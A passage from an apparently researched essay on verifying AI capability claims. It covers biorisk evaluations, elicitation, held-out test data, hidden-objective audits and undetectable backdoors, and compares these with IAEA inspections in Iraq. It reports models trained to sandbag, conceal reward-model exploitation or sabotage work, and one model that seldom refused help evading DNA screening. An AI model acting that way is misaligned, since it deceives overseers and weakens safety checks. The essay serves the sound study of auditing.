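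Deloitte's biosecurity specialists also questioned the model over three days, with no fixed threshold, and reported on whether releasing it without ASL-3 safeguards would meaningfully increase the risk. They noted substantially increased risk in certain parts of the process, but also found critical errors that would have stopped many people from succeeding in practice.

The tests therefore gave mixed results. They would have triggered ASL-3 under a rule requiring only one result over its limit, but not under a rule requiring most results to be over. In its full report on the decision, Anthropic relied on the model's "clearly superior performance" compared with its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 3.7, and cited neither kind of rule. Under the policy then in force, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer made the final decision. Perrigo's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards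 at Anthropic* reports that the company's chief scientist believed the newest models might be able to help would-be terrorists create biological weapons.

Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* explains why the company could act without settling whether its model had reached the capability threshold. The policy requires the higher standard unless the company has determined that the model is sufficiently far below the threshold. Anthropic added more than 100 security controls, some of which limit how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights, and classifiers that block a narrow class of weapons-related answers. It kept the option of removing the protections if later tests showed that the model was below the threshold.

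Allocating the burden of proof this way partly compensates for the impossibility of proving that a capability is absent. Suppose safeguards cost 1 unit and would prevent an expected loss of 50 units if the model is dangerous. They are worth having if the probability of danger is above 2%, even without proof either way. But somebody still has to estimate that probability, and a company that pays for the safeguards might estimate it differently from the people who would suffer the loss.

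### OpenAI's High and Critical ratings

OpenAI has taken a similar approach. Its April 2025 framework defined "High" biological and chemical capability as the ability to give a novice meaningful help that would let them create a known threat. In July 2025, ChatGPT agent became the first model the company treated as High in biology. OpenAI said it was doing so as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the model had reached the threshold. Under the framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation to the company's leadership, which makes the final decision.

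By November 2026 the High rating had become routine. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that both new models, GPT-6.2 Astra and the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol, were rated High for biology and chemistry and Critical for cybersecurity. In a third category, the ability to speed up AI research, Astra was rated High and Sol was below that level.

The harder biological question is now whether a model has reached Critical, which the 2025 framework defined partly as enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) lists separate groups of tests for High and Critical, followed by "additional informational assessments". Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, quotes the descriptions of three exploratory tests:

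- Bio-Probe gives the model a hypothesis and the design of an experiment, and asks for the probability that the experiment will support the hypothesis.
- EUREKA-Bench asks it to develop new methods for predictions in computational biology. The test measures accuracy on hidden results and grades novelty separately.
- A simulated laboratory, built by Sequitur Research, measures how much of an experiment on three harmless organisms the model can carry out by itself.

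A program can score the first test and the accuracy part of the second. Scoring novelty requires a grader with some idea of what counts as new. None of the scores directly measures whether a model could help an expert make a new weapon, and OpenAI presents the first two tests as exploratory.

SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests AI models for biological risks, also examined several versions of Astra before its release, including one without any biological safeguards. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes a highly capable model with mixed changes from earlier ones "rather than a distinct step change". The most consequential finding was that an early version rarely refused requests to help evade DNA screening when testers switched off the separate classifiers that screen for biological misuse. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused every such request.

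The two findings differ in the way that showing something is present differs from showing it is absent. Each answer to a screening-evasion request was enough to prove that the safeguard had failed, so OpenAI had a definite problem to fix. The conclusion about capabilities rested on a range of benchmarks and on a judgment about how large a change must be to count as a step.

### Novel weapons and Claude Mythos

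Anthropic's recent decisions about biological capabilities also concern experts rather than novices. The system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 defines two thresholds. CB-1 is the ability to meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. CB-2 is the ability to functionally replace the rare experts whose scarcity limits the development of new chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic judges that its recent Mythos models have reached CB-1 but not CB-2.

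Anthropic's confidence in its CB-2 judgments has varied. For Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it used expert questioning and trials with human participants, according to its card. *Section 2*, an online summary, reports that more than twelve experts gave the model's help a median score of 2 out of 4 and found that it saved meaningful time but did not consistently produce new insights. For Mythos 5, Anthropic again decided that CB-2 was not reached but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It thought that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic held its judgment "with some uncertainty".

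In November 2026, teams tested the next model, Mythos 5.2, by using it to work on two scenarios, one about viruses that infect bacteria and one about rare-earth metals. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the main results in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.5. Of the 32 participants, 27 said that without the model they could not have finished in the 16 hours available. But no team's report has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic found that the model often misjudged how new or relevant an idea was. Anthropic concluded that the model had not reached CB-2.

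The feasibility scores are better evidence for that conclusion than the participants' statements are against it, because people are poor judges of how much AI helps them. In a 2025 trial by METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, experienced programmers believed that AI tools had made them 20% faster when they had taken 19% longer. A control group, like the one in the Opus 4 trial, avoids this problem but requires more experts.

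Mowshowitz agrees with the decision on CB-2 but objects that Anthropic has not said what higher number would have changed it. He describes the process as gathering a lot of data and then going by "vibes". Without a stated number, an outsider can repeat every calculation and still be unable to check the conclusion. But the Opus 4 trial had stated numbers, and Anthropic was right not to follow them mechanically.

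Another weakness is that developers compare each model with the one before. Warhead inspectors compare every object with the same reference. If a developer replaces the reference at each release, five successive models could each be 15% more capable than the last, and the fifth would be about twice as capable as the original even though no single increase stood out. Anthropic raised this danger in the Opus 4 card and declined to treat similar scores on a creative-biology test as strong evidence that a model was safe. Keeping an old model as a permanent reference would help if the tests still had room to measure improvement. Sonnet 3.7 had already beaten the experts on the virology questions with images, so that test could no longer show much about Opus 4.

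Companies can also change their thresholds. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) includes updated thresholds for novel weapons and for automating AI research. A company may have good reasons to revise a threshold as it learns more, but a verifier would want to know whether the revision would change the verdict on an older model.

### Elicitation

Every result above depends on elicitation, the effort to bring out the most a model can do. On ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test, for example, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% with the standard setup and 100% with a setup adapted for OpenAI's models, according to figures from the test's organiser, ARC Prize, that Mowshowitz quoted in November 2026. If a treaty banned models that score above 80% on a test of weapons skills that was equally sensitive to setup, better software around a legal model could make it illegal without any change to the model itself.

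Even with the setup fixed, testers must decide how to count repeated attempts. Opus 4 averaged 45% on the creative-biology questions, but 81% if graders took the best of 30 answers to each question. Anthropic used the average, reasoning that an attacker could not tell which of the 30 answers was right. That was sensible for a novice, but the higher figure might be more accurate for an expert who can spot a good idea or a user with a laboratory to test several.

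A model's test score also depends on the budget it is given. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment published on the forum LessWrong, questions a test in which the model designs and analyses RNA sequences. People had two to three hours, while the model had one million tokens, a graphics chip and two hours of tool use. The reviewers estimate that the people received 2 to 10 times the resources. The review therefore recommends giving the model a larger budget or charting how its score changes as the budget grows. If the score is still rising at the largest budget tested, the test has not found the model's limit.

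Testers also choose which version of the model to examine. Companies often use a "helpful-only" version, trained without the usual refusals, because a refusal could hide an ability that an attacker might later unlock. The helpful-only version isn't always the most capable. Anthropic found that the final Claude 4 models, with their normal training, outscored the helpful-only ones on one of the long virology tasks.

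Further training can reveal abilities that prompting does not. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), Greenblatt and colleagues trained models to perform badly unless the prompt contained a password. Further training on a few high-quality demonstrations was often enough to recover the full ability without the password. A verifier who can only send prompts could therefore miss a deliberately hidden capability that a verifier with permission to train the model would find.

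A model might also underperform on purpose, without instruction from its developer. Anthropic's August report lists as a limitation of its analysis the possibility that a model has stronger covert capabilities, and more awareness of being tested, than the company believes. Investigating that possibility involves searching for hidden aims, which requires different methods.

A proof can establish that the committed model scored below 50% on these tasks with this software, budget and amount of further training, but not that the testers made a good enough effort to bring out the capability. To assess that effort, an auditor can consider what a determined attacker would do that the testers didn't, and try it. If a serious attempt by a separate team raises the score only slightly, the original result becomes more believable, but the auditor still has to decide when to stop testing.

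### Test data the developer has not seen

A score can mislead if the developer knew the test questions in advance. Luck and colleagues found that a model certified at over 99% accuracy on known test data could score under 30% on fresh data from the same source. The cryptographic proof was valid, but it covered only the known data. Six of the nine published certification schemes they examined were at least partly open to this manipulation.

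Their fix makes the test data independent of both the model and its training data. As in zkLLMPoT, the developer must commit to the model before seeing the test.

The old predicate was "the committed model scores at least 99% on S", where S is a set of test cases. The new one adds that the auditor drew S at random from an agreed source after the commitment. Statistics then connect the score to the model's behaviour on other cases from that source. A model with a true accuracy of 30% has a chance of only about 1 in 10⁵⁰ of getting at least 99 of 100 fresh cases right. Smaller gaps need more cases. By a standard bound, the chance that the score on n fresh cases exceeds the true accuracy by t or more is at most

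e^(−2nt²)

With 1,000 cases and t = 0.05, that is about 0.7%.

Once the developer has seen much of a test set, the auditor can't safely use it again, even for a different model from the same company. Luck and colleagues therefore stress the need to keep sampling new data. Sealed hardware could keep questions usable for longer by running them without showing them to the developer, although even a pass or fail result reveals some information.

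A developer may want its model to score low on a test for dangerous capabilities. It could train the model to fail known weapons questions while leaving its wider knowledge intact. New questions would expose this, because the model would not have learned to fail them. Accidental leakage of test answers into training data tends to raise scores instead. In some of the computational-biology tests of Opus 4, models could score well by recalling published results, which made them look better at original analysis than they were.

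OpenAI's Bio-Probe uses 21 experimental results from seven academics who ran the experiments in 2025 or 2026 and had not shared the results publicly, so the model could not have read the answers. The small number of results is a drawback because a single experiment would change the score by almost five percentage points if a grader counted each prediction simply as right or wrong.

The repair works for any property that a program can score on a sample, but someone must still choose where the auditor's sample comes from. A thousand new questions about published virology test how well a model answers such questions, but may reveal little about whether it can guide a beginner through a failed experiment. They also would not reveal an ability that the model shows only when given a password, because questions from an ordinary source would not contain the password. After the Opus 4 decision, Ho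 and Berg (2025) examined this problem in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, asking whether companies' tests capture the danger of amateurs developing biological weapons. Answering that requires a theory of what stops amateurs today, which a better predicate does not provide.

### How reliable the experts are

Expert judgment fills these gaps, but the panels are often small. For Mythos 5.1, the outside reviewers thought the expert evaluations might have involved fewer than ten people, with only three giving feedback on chemical weapons. A single specialist spent two days assessing whether Opus 4 could help experts design new biological threats. Suppose each specialist independently has a 20% chance of noticing a serious use that the test plan overlooked. A panel of three would miss it 51% of the time, and a panel of twelve would miss it 7% of the time.

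Experts also grade inconsistently. Anthropic considered the weapons knowledge questions unreliable because people marked the answers, and Opus 4 scored slightly lower on them than two older models. Clear rubrics and several graders per answer reduce the inconsistency, but they do less about blind spots the graders share, for example if all of them come from academic virology and none has had to obtain materials in secret.

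Disagreement is harder to interpret when the experts have seen the same evidence. Mowshowitz accepted Anthropic's biological assessment of Mythos 5.2 but rejected its conclusion that the model had not reached a threshold for automating AI research. He cited METR's estimate that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. For Mythos 5, Anthropic had reported that METR's testing was consistent with its own conclusion on AI research. The dispute over Mythos 5.2 was partly about what the threshold meant, which more testing would not resolve.

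Auditors also have little time. SecureBio received access to GPT-6.2 Astra on October 26, 2026, and delivered preliminary findings four days later. It received updated versions on November 6 and sent its final report on November 13, four days before the public release. That was enough time to find and fix the weak refusals, but it would be little time to train a model further, try many setups or run a trial with human participants. The reviewers of Mythos 5.1 warn that slow, expert-led tests may become impractical as models improve faster, and urge developers to build more automated ones. They knew of no new automated test for CB-2 since May 28, 2026.

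The developer controls most of what an outsider sees. It chooses the testers, the versions and the deadline, and it may decide what they can publish. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports evaluations by the UK's AI Security Institute and by Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI, but these concerned the model's alignment and how well people can monitor it. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic let outside testers examine a near-final version for some risks, including autonomy, but disclosed no independent assessment of chemical and biological risks. Based on the public evidence, the reviewers agreed with Anthropic's conclusion, but they were still highly concerned that no third party had checked the private evidence. They suggest that an assessor could at least see all the data behind a decision, ask follow-up questions and publish a conclusion, as SecureBio did for one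 of Anthropic's risk reports.

Technical checks could remove some of this dependence. A developer could publish a cryptographic commitment to each version it gives to testers, and a program could later confirm that the released model has the same weights, or list which safeguards changed. Sealed hardware could show that the reported scores came from the agreed tests. These checks would prevent a developer from substituting a weaker model and leave the auditor more time for questions that need an expert.

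Auditors may also report less truthfully when the company they audit pays them. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment in Gujarat, India, where factories normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck some of their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories reduced their pollution. Random assignment and central payment would be easier to apply to AI audits than rechecking. A second team can measure smoke from the same chimney, but it may disagree with the first about what a model's answers mean.

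### The auditors promised for the end of 2026

On September 29, 2026, six American AI companies signed a White House accord on AI safety, promising to appoint outside auditors. The accord set no dates, and Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, describe it as a set of voluntary commitments. According to Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, it focuses on independent audits and strong internal controls.

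The government's AI task force set the dates on December 3, when it met SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. Each company has until December 31 to hire an outside auditor and set up an internal team, both of which will monitor the safety of its models, according to the White House statement in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. By the same day, each is to announce a plan for technical controls that monitor models' alignment and keep them from accessing computer systems in unexpected ways. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by January 31, 2027, and the companies will aim to have an independent board committee review compliance by then.

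Most of these milestones are easy to verify, such as signing a contract with an auditor by December 31. Whether the auditor can reach a sound judgment about a dangerous capability depends on terms that the published milestones don't specify, such as access to versions without safeguards, permission to train them further and freedom to publish an unwelcome finding. The companies will also hire their own auditors, as the factories in Gujarat did.

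In *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, Stan (2026) notes that the pledges are voluntary and that the auditors have no set date for finishing their work. A company could therefore meet the deadline and still release several more models before its auditor reports on the first.

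## Searching a model for a hidden objective

A test for a dangerous capability starts with a specific task, but a hidden objective could be almost anything. An auditor who suspects a model has one must notice something odd, guess at a cause, check the guess and use the result to choose the next question. To measure how well this works, researchers train models to have a hidden objective or behaviour, then ask people or AI systems to find it without telling them what it is.

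### The 2025 blind audit

In Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), one group of researchers trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to seek high scores from reward models, the AI systems that grade a chatbot's answers during training. They taught it 52 supposed flaws in reward models, such as giving higher scores to any recipe that includes chocolate, and trained it to exploit most of them without revealing why. Four other teams then investigated the model without knowing any of this.

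The teams began with an open-ended investigation. The organisers then showed them one of the odd behaviours and asked them to find its root cause and other behaviours with the same cause. Three of the four teams answered correctly. In the best-performing team, one researcher found the decisive evidence in 90 minutes.

The teams used different methods, but their main findings form a chain:

1. **Odd answers.** In conversation, the model put chocolate in a sushi recipe and explained vaguely that it added depth of flavour.
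2. **Self-ratings.** When auditors asked it to rate its own personality, it gave itself 8.5 out of 10 for sycophancy, which raised the question of whom it was trying to please.
3. **A slip.** Auditors started its answer for it with text that resembled private notes. It sometimes continued that it should avoid mentioning reward models.
4. **Internal activity.** A sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into recognisable concepts, linked the odd answers to training documents about flaws in reward models.
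5. **The documents.** Once the teams had these, they could read the full list of flaws or ask the model about them.

Somebody writing a list of test questions beforehand would have had little reason to ask about reward models.

The best-performing team found the documents by giving the model a sentence about an AI with "potentially concerning behaviors" and looking at which concepts became active. Anthropic later discovered that searching the training data for text similar to that sentence worked just as well. The sparse autoencoder was more useful for explaining a particular answer. Searching the data for text similar to a chocolate omelette recipe turned up only other recipes, but the concepts active while the model wrote the recipe included flaws in reward models. The researchers switched those concepts on and off and confirmed that the concepts caused the model to add chocolate.

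The team that failed was the only one without access to the training data. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) also concludes that success relied heavily on that access. But only one team lacked the data, and the organisers also varied the teams' access to the model itself.

### AI investigators

In July 2025, Anthropic gave the same model to AI agents that could talk to it, search its training data and examine its internal activity. According to *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, a single agent found the hidden objective in 13% of attempts. Agents often fixated on an early hypothesis. Running many of them in parallel and combining their findings raised the success rate to 42%. The researchers had used this model while developing the agents, so the agents might do worse on an unfamiliar one.

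Testing on a single model can't show which methods work in general. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses 56 models, made by planting each of 14 behaviours in four ways. One behaviour is a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and another is giving only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. Some models learned their behaviour from example conversations and others from documents describing it. All were trained further, by one of two methods, to stop them from confessing.

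The investigator was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small 2025 model. It wrote up to about 25,000 tokens while investigating, then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. A run counted as a success if any guess was right. The researchers ran the agent 16 times on each model, for a total of 896 runs per set of tools.

| What the investigator could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Conversation only | 35.5% |
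| Conversation, plus results from a standard set of test scenarios | 30.9% |
| Conversation, plus a tool that pushes the model's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |
| Conversation, plus a helper that starts the model's answers for it | 51.6% |
| Conversation, plus a helper that makes the model write the user's messages | 53.2% |
| Conversation, plus a helper that makes the model continue raw text | 58.0% |

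The helpers in the last three rows are AI models that write many varied prompts. When the investigator had to write its own prompts for the same techniques, it did no better than it did with conversation alone.

How often investigators succeeded depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the target. Averaged across tools, investigators succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest type of model and 22.2% on the hardest. On the hardest type, no tool improved on plain conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points.

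### Comparing people, AI investigators and fixed tests

Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) make the closest comparison between a person and an AI auditor in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*. They prepared five versions of a Claude model and trained three of them to sabotage work at Anthropic, without training them to hide it. An AI agent produced about 2,100 test conversations from about 700 starting instructions, then scored and summarised them. Its overall report and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs.

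A researcher who does this job for Anthropic's real releases then worked with the agent's output. He sorted all five models correctly within the two hours allowed, mainly by reading the conversations with the most worrying scores. The agent had already flagged most of the incriminating conversations, but its summary didn't single them out from thousands of others. The agent needed a person's help partly because the two innocent models also behaved erratically. Treutlein and colleagues think it would have succeeded alone if the comparison had been with the better-behaved Claude model that Anthropic released.

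People can also do badly. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a team that tried to identify models that deliberately underperform on tests. Two of the five models did so unless the prompt contained a password. The other three did not, but their makers could give them distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives. After 160 person-hours of reading answers, trying prompts and examining internal activity, the team classified one model correctly, fewer than the two or three expected on average from random guessing. It missed one of the underperforming models and wrongly flagged all three of the others.

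Training a model on a single correct answer from the relevant test worked better than the team's judgment. It restored the full ability of both underperformers, but it sometimes also raised the scores of models that were not underperforming, so it was better at removing underperformance than at identifying it. Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers use it to remove underperformance.

*AuditBench* offers partial evidence about fixed test batteries. Its standard scenarios came from 106 instructions written in advance, but an AI agent expanded each into a conversation, and the investigator could still ask its own questions. Investigators given the results of these scenarios identified excessive deference to users in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17 with conversation alone. But they identified an unusual concern for animal welfare in only 37 runs, down from 60. Many of the instructions concerned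 high-stakes sabotage, and investigators who read the results spent less time exploring for themselves.

No study has given human teams, AI investigators and a fixed battery of tests the same models, access and time. In the 2025 exercise, all three human teams with access to the training data succeeded, while a single agent succeeded in 13% of attempts. However, a team could divide the work among several researchers. The AI investigators in these studies are also older than the best current models.

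### Access and judgment

An auditor may succeed by having better evidence or by using it better. The experiments vary both, but several keep one of the two mostly constant.

| Experiment | Kept the same | Changed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, March 2025 | Model | Teams and their access | 3 of 3 teams succeeded with training data, 0 of 1 without |
| Anthropic, July 2025 | Model and tools | One agent or many combined | 13% became 42% |
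| Taylor and colleagues | Models and team | Permission to train the models, plus 80 person-hours | 1 of 5 models correct became 2 of 5 |
| Treutlein and colleagues | Models and test conversations | A person reviewed the agent's work | 1 of 3 saboteurs exposed became all 5 models correct |

The cleanest test of access reused the model from the 2025 exercise. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) introduces a tool that translates a model's internal activity into ordinary text. During the tool's training, one AI describes the activity and another tries to reconstruct it from the description alone, so an uninformative description scores badly. An AI agent audited the model without access to the model's training data. It found the hidden objective in 12% to 15% of attempts with the new tool and in under 3% with other tools. The descriptions can contain invented details, so Anthropic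 looks for recurring themes and tries to confirm them in other ways.

More access did not always help. A longer account in the Transformer Circuits Thread, an online research series, reports that agents did better when they could search only the data from the first stage of training, which contained the crucial documents. Agents with data from every stage assumed that the problem had started later and mostly searched the data from later stages.

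Sheshadri and colleagues found similar failures in *AuditBench*. The agent never tried the raw-text technique in two-thirds of the runs that offered it without a helper. Other agents read accurate descriptions of a model growing steadily more enthusiastic during conversations, but misdiagnosed the behavior as flattery.

These results suggest that an auditor needs both the right evidence and a good sense of where to look. Under a treaty, the evidence may be the harder of the two to arrange, because training data is among the secrets a developer most wants to protect.

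### From a suspicion to a written test

Sheshadri and colleagues observe that checking a hypothesis about a model is easy compared with finding the right one. An auditor who suspects that a model adds chocolate to savoury dishes can write a complete test in a few lines. After the developer commits to the model, a program draws 50 requests for savoury recipes at random, runs the model on them and looks for the word "chocolate". If the model adds chocolate to one recipe in ten, the test has a 99.5% chance (1 − 0.9⁵⁰) of finding at least one case. "No recipe contained chocolate" is an ordinary predicate, which the developer could prove without revealing the weights.

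Testing for the objective behind the behaviour takes more thought, because the model from the 2025 exercise might have learned many separate habits instead. To check, its makers had trained it to exploit only 47 of the 52 flaws, and they then tested it on the other five and on new ones that they described to it during testing. It exploited these too, which separate habits would not explain. Anyone could repeat this test, but only after guessing that the model was trying to please reward models.

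The same approach works for behaviour that nobody planted. In *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026), an AI agent investigates a surprising answer by editing the prompt and measuring how often the behaviour recurs. Google's Gemma model misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 answers. The agent suspected that the function's parameter names, "max" and "min", were misleading the model. When the agent changed the names to "a" and "b", Gemma made the error in only one of 30 answers. The researchers don't treat the agent's explanations as reliable, but anyone can rerun the experiments. An investigation costs about one or two dollars.

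AI systems can write the tests too. One of Anthropic's 2025 agents takes a description of a behaviour and builds a test for it. In 88% of runs, the test distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it. The failures mostly involved subtle or rare behaviours.

Unreliable investigators are also more useful when their reports are easy to test. If ten agents each have an independent 13% chance of finding a hidden objective, there is a 75% chance that at least one will. But an auditor needs a way to check their reports to know which one to believe.

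A behaviour can be easy to name but hard to trigger. An auditor may suspect that a model omits safety warnings in some situation without knowing which. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, propose training the model briefly on blatant examples of the behaviour while allowing only a fraction p of the trainable weights to change. A model that already has the behaviour should learn to show it openly with fewer adjustable weights. They calculate

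R = e(p) / e(1)

where e(p) is how strongly the model shows the behaviour after this training and e(1) is the result when all the trainable weights can change. Alibaba's Qwen3.6 model sometimes claims to have run code when it hasn't. With p at 5%, R was 0.64 for that behaviour and zero for two others that a large search had not found in the model, angry outbursts and recommending hard drugs.

The method also distinguished seven *AuditBench* models from the model they were built from. But an R of 0.64 means little by itself, so the auditor needs another model or behaviour for comparison, much as warhead inspectors need a reference object. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* describes two other methods that rely on a reference model. Kane and colleagues have not compared their method with simpler ones in a realistic audit.

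Each of these tests covers only the behaviour that somebody named. A model could pass all of them and still have an objective that no auditor thought of.

### Planted and natural objectives

Planted objectives may be easier to find than natural ones, because researchers usually add them in a short burst of specialised training, which can leave obvious traces inside the model. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) used seven methods to train 61 small models to have harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food. They adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often, but tools that read internal activity still varied greatly in how well they revealed the quirk. Quirks were often harder to find when the researchers worked them into the normal training data, and harder still when a model had learned them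 from another model's outputs.

*How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) likewise found that the training method affected how well an AI investigator uncovered planted demographic biases in medical reasoning. A high success rate in one exercise may therefore depend as much on how its organisers trained the model as on the auditor.

Tools that helped with planted behaviours may not help with natural ones. Karvonen and colleagues asked an AI agent to predict whether particular changes to a prompt would alter a model's natural behaviour. Three tools for reading the model's internal activity, including the one that produces text, did not improve the agent's predictions over reading the conversation alone. The cause and the behaviour often both appeared in the tools' outputs, but the causal link between them almost never did. The experiment tested prediction, however, and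 an auditor searching for an unknown objective might still get a useful hint from the same output.

Planted behaviours could also be harder to find than accidental ones, because researchers often train their models to conceal the behaviour they planted. Taylor and colleagues point out that they trained underperformance directly into their models, so an auditor could not catch it in a model's written reasoning. Their exercise most closely resembles a developer setting out to deceive inspectors.

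The auditors also had an unrealistic advantage. In the 2025 exercise they knew that something was wrong with the model, and the organisers eventually showed them an example. *AuditBench* contains no innocent models, so its investigator never had to decide whether to report that it had found nothing. That decision can be difficult in exercises that include innocent models. The auditor in the sabotage study saw warning signs in both innocent models, although he correctly put the chance that each was a saboteur below 50%.

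### Behaviour that no efficient auditor can find

Some hidden behaviour is undetectable to any auditor with realistic computing power. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company wants to be able to change the decision on any application by altering a few of its digits.

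It can do this with a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The altered model gives the same decision as the original unless the last digits of the application form a valid signature of the rest, in which case it reverses the decision. An auditor who can only submit applications would have to forge a signature to find an application on which the models differ. More imagination, a faster AI system or knowing which behaviour to look for wouldn't help, because nobody without the key can write an input that triggers the reversal.

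An auditor with the weights might notice the part of the model that checks signatures. But for two simple types of model, Goldwasser and colleagues also prove that no efficient algorithm can tell a backdoored model from an honestly trained one, even with all the weights and training data, provided that certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe. For these models, a test like the one by Kane and colleagues would fail too. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) stresses that the proof applies only to very specific training methods.

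If a model misbehaves only on inputs chosen by a cryptographic function, an outsider can't predict which inputs those are. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) argues that tools that read the model's internal activity face a similar limit, because that activity is calculated from the input. This argument is doubtful when the secret key is inside the model, because the model then has to compute whether the trigger is present, and a tool might be able to read the result.

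Evidence from outside the model can sometimes overcome these limits. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) recommends giving evaluators a source of information that the system under evaluation does not control. In the stronger construction by Goldwasser and colleagues, the company uses the agreed data and training method and tampers only with the random numbers. The bank could supply those numbers itself and require a proof that the company used them, though this would require considerably more computation from the company. The proof would rule out this backdoor, which no auditor could have found by examining the model, but not a hidden objective that the model acquired through the agreed training.

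## Iraq's nuclear programme and the inspectors' follow-up

Most audits for hidden objectives have been exercises whose organisers knew the answer. Nuclear inspectors in Iraq had to work out whether a government was hiding a weapons programme, and nobody could confirm their conclusions. Before 1991 they relied mainly on accounting, which was correct about the material Iraq had declared but missed a large secret programme. In 2002 and 2003 they investigated Iraq's attempts to buy aluminium tubes and correctly judged what the tubes were for, which most American intelligence agencies got wrong.

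### Accounting for declared material

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries without nuclear weapons use their nuclear material only for peaceful purposes. Iraq accepted these checks as a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The operator of each nuclear facility keeps accounts of its material, and inspectors verify them with an equation:

MUF = (B + I − R) − E

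MUF stands for "material unaccounted for". B is the amount of material at the start of a period, I is what the facility received or produced, R is what it sent away, and E is the amount measured at the end. If a plant starts with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 800 kg and ships 790 kg, it should have 110 kg left. If a stocktaking finds 107 kg, MUF is 3 kg.

The IAEA compares such losses with a "significant quantity", which is 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. Its safeguards glossary defines this as roughly the amount from which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive cannot be excluded. *The IAEA's “Significant Quantity”*, from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, warns against treating it as the minimum needed for a bomb. The US government has mentioned a hypothetical device with 4 kg of plutonium, half the significant quantity.

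MUF is rarely zero, because instruments have errors and material sticks inside pipes. Inspectors therefore need a threshold for raising an alarm. If σ is the standard deviation of the measurement error in MUF, a threshold of 1.645σ gives false alarms 5% of the time. To also catch an 8 kg loss 95% of the time, inspectors need σ to be at most about 2.4 kg. A plant that handles 800 kg of plutonium a year can achieve this with an error of 0.3%. At a plant that handles 8,000 kg with the same relative error, σ is 24 kg, and the chance of catching an 8 kg loss falls to about 9%. Inspectors also use seals and cameras, partly because accounting becomes less sensitive as plants get larger.

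Iraq had no plant of that size. Its most sensitive declared material was fuel for research reactors, which inspectors could count and measure. The timing of inspections was a greater weakness. The IAEA estimates that a state could turn unused highly enriched fuel into metal for a bomb in one to three weeks, but its inspectors visited Iraq only twice a year. Iraq later disclosed that it had tried to recover highly enriched uranium from its reactor fuel (Baute 2004, *Timeline Iraq*).

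### The programme outside the accounts

Iraq's declared facilities were at the Tuwaitha Nuclear Research Centre near Baghdad. *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq* (Thorne, 1992) lists two research reactors, a small fuel laboratory and a store, which took up little more than a quarter of the site. Iraq carried out much of its secret work in the other buildings.

After the 1991 Gulf War, the United Nations Security Council gave the IAEA much wider rights to search. The first team arrived in May and split into two groups. One group looked for the declared nuclear material and soon found most of it. Iraqi staff had moved some of the fuel during the bombing and buried it in pits on farmland, and they showed the inspectors where it was.

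The other group looked for signs of undeclared work. At Tarmiya, where Iraq said it made transformers, inspectors noticed a huge power supply and many identical electrical cabinets, which did not fit that purpose. Experts who had worked on uranium enrichment for the American atomic bomb in the 1940s studied the team's photographs. Meanwhile, reconnaissance pictures showed Iraqis digging up large buried discs just after the inspectors had left.

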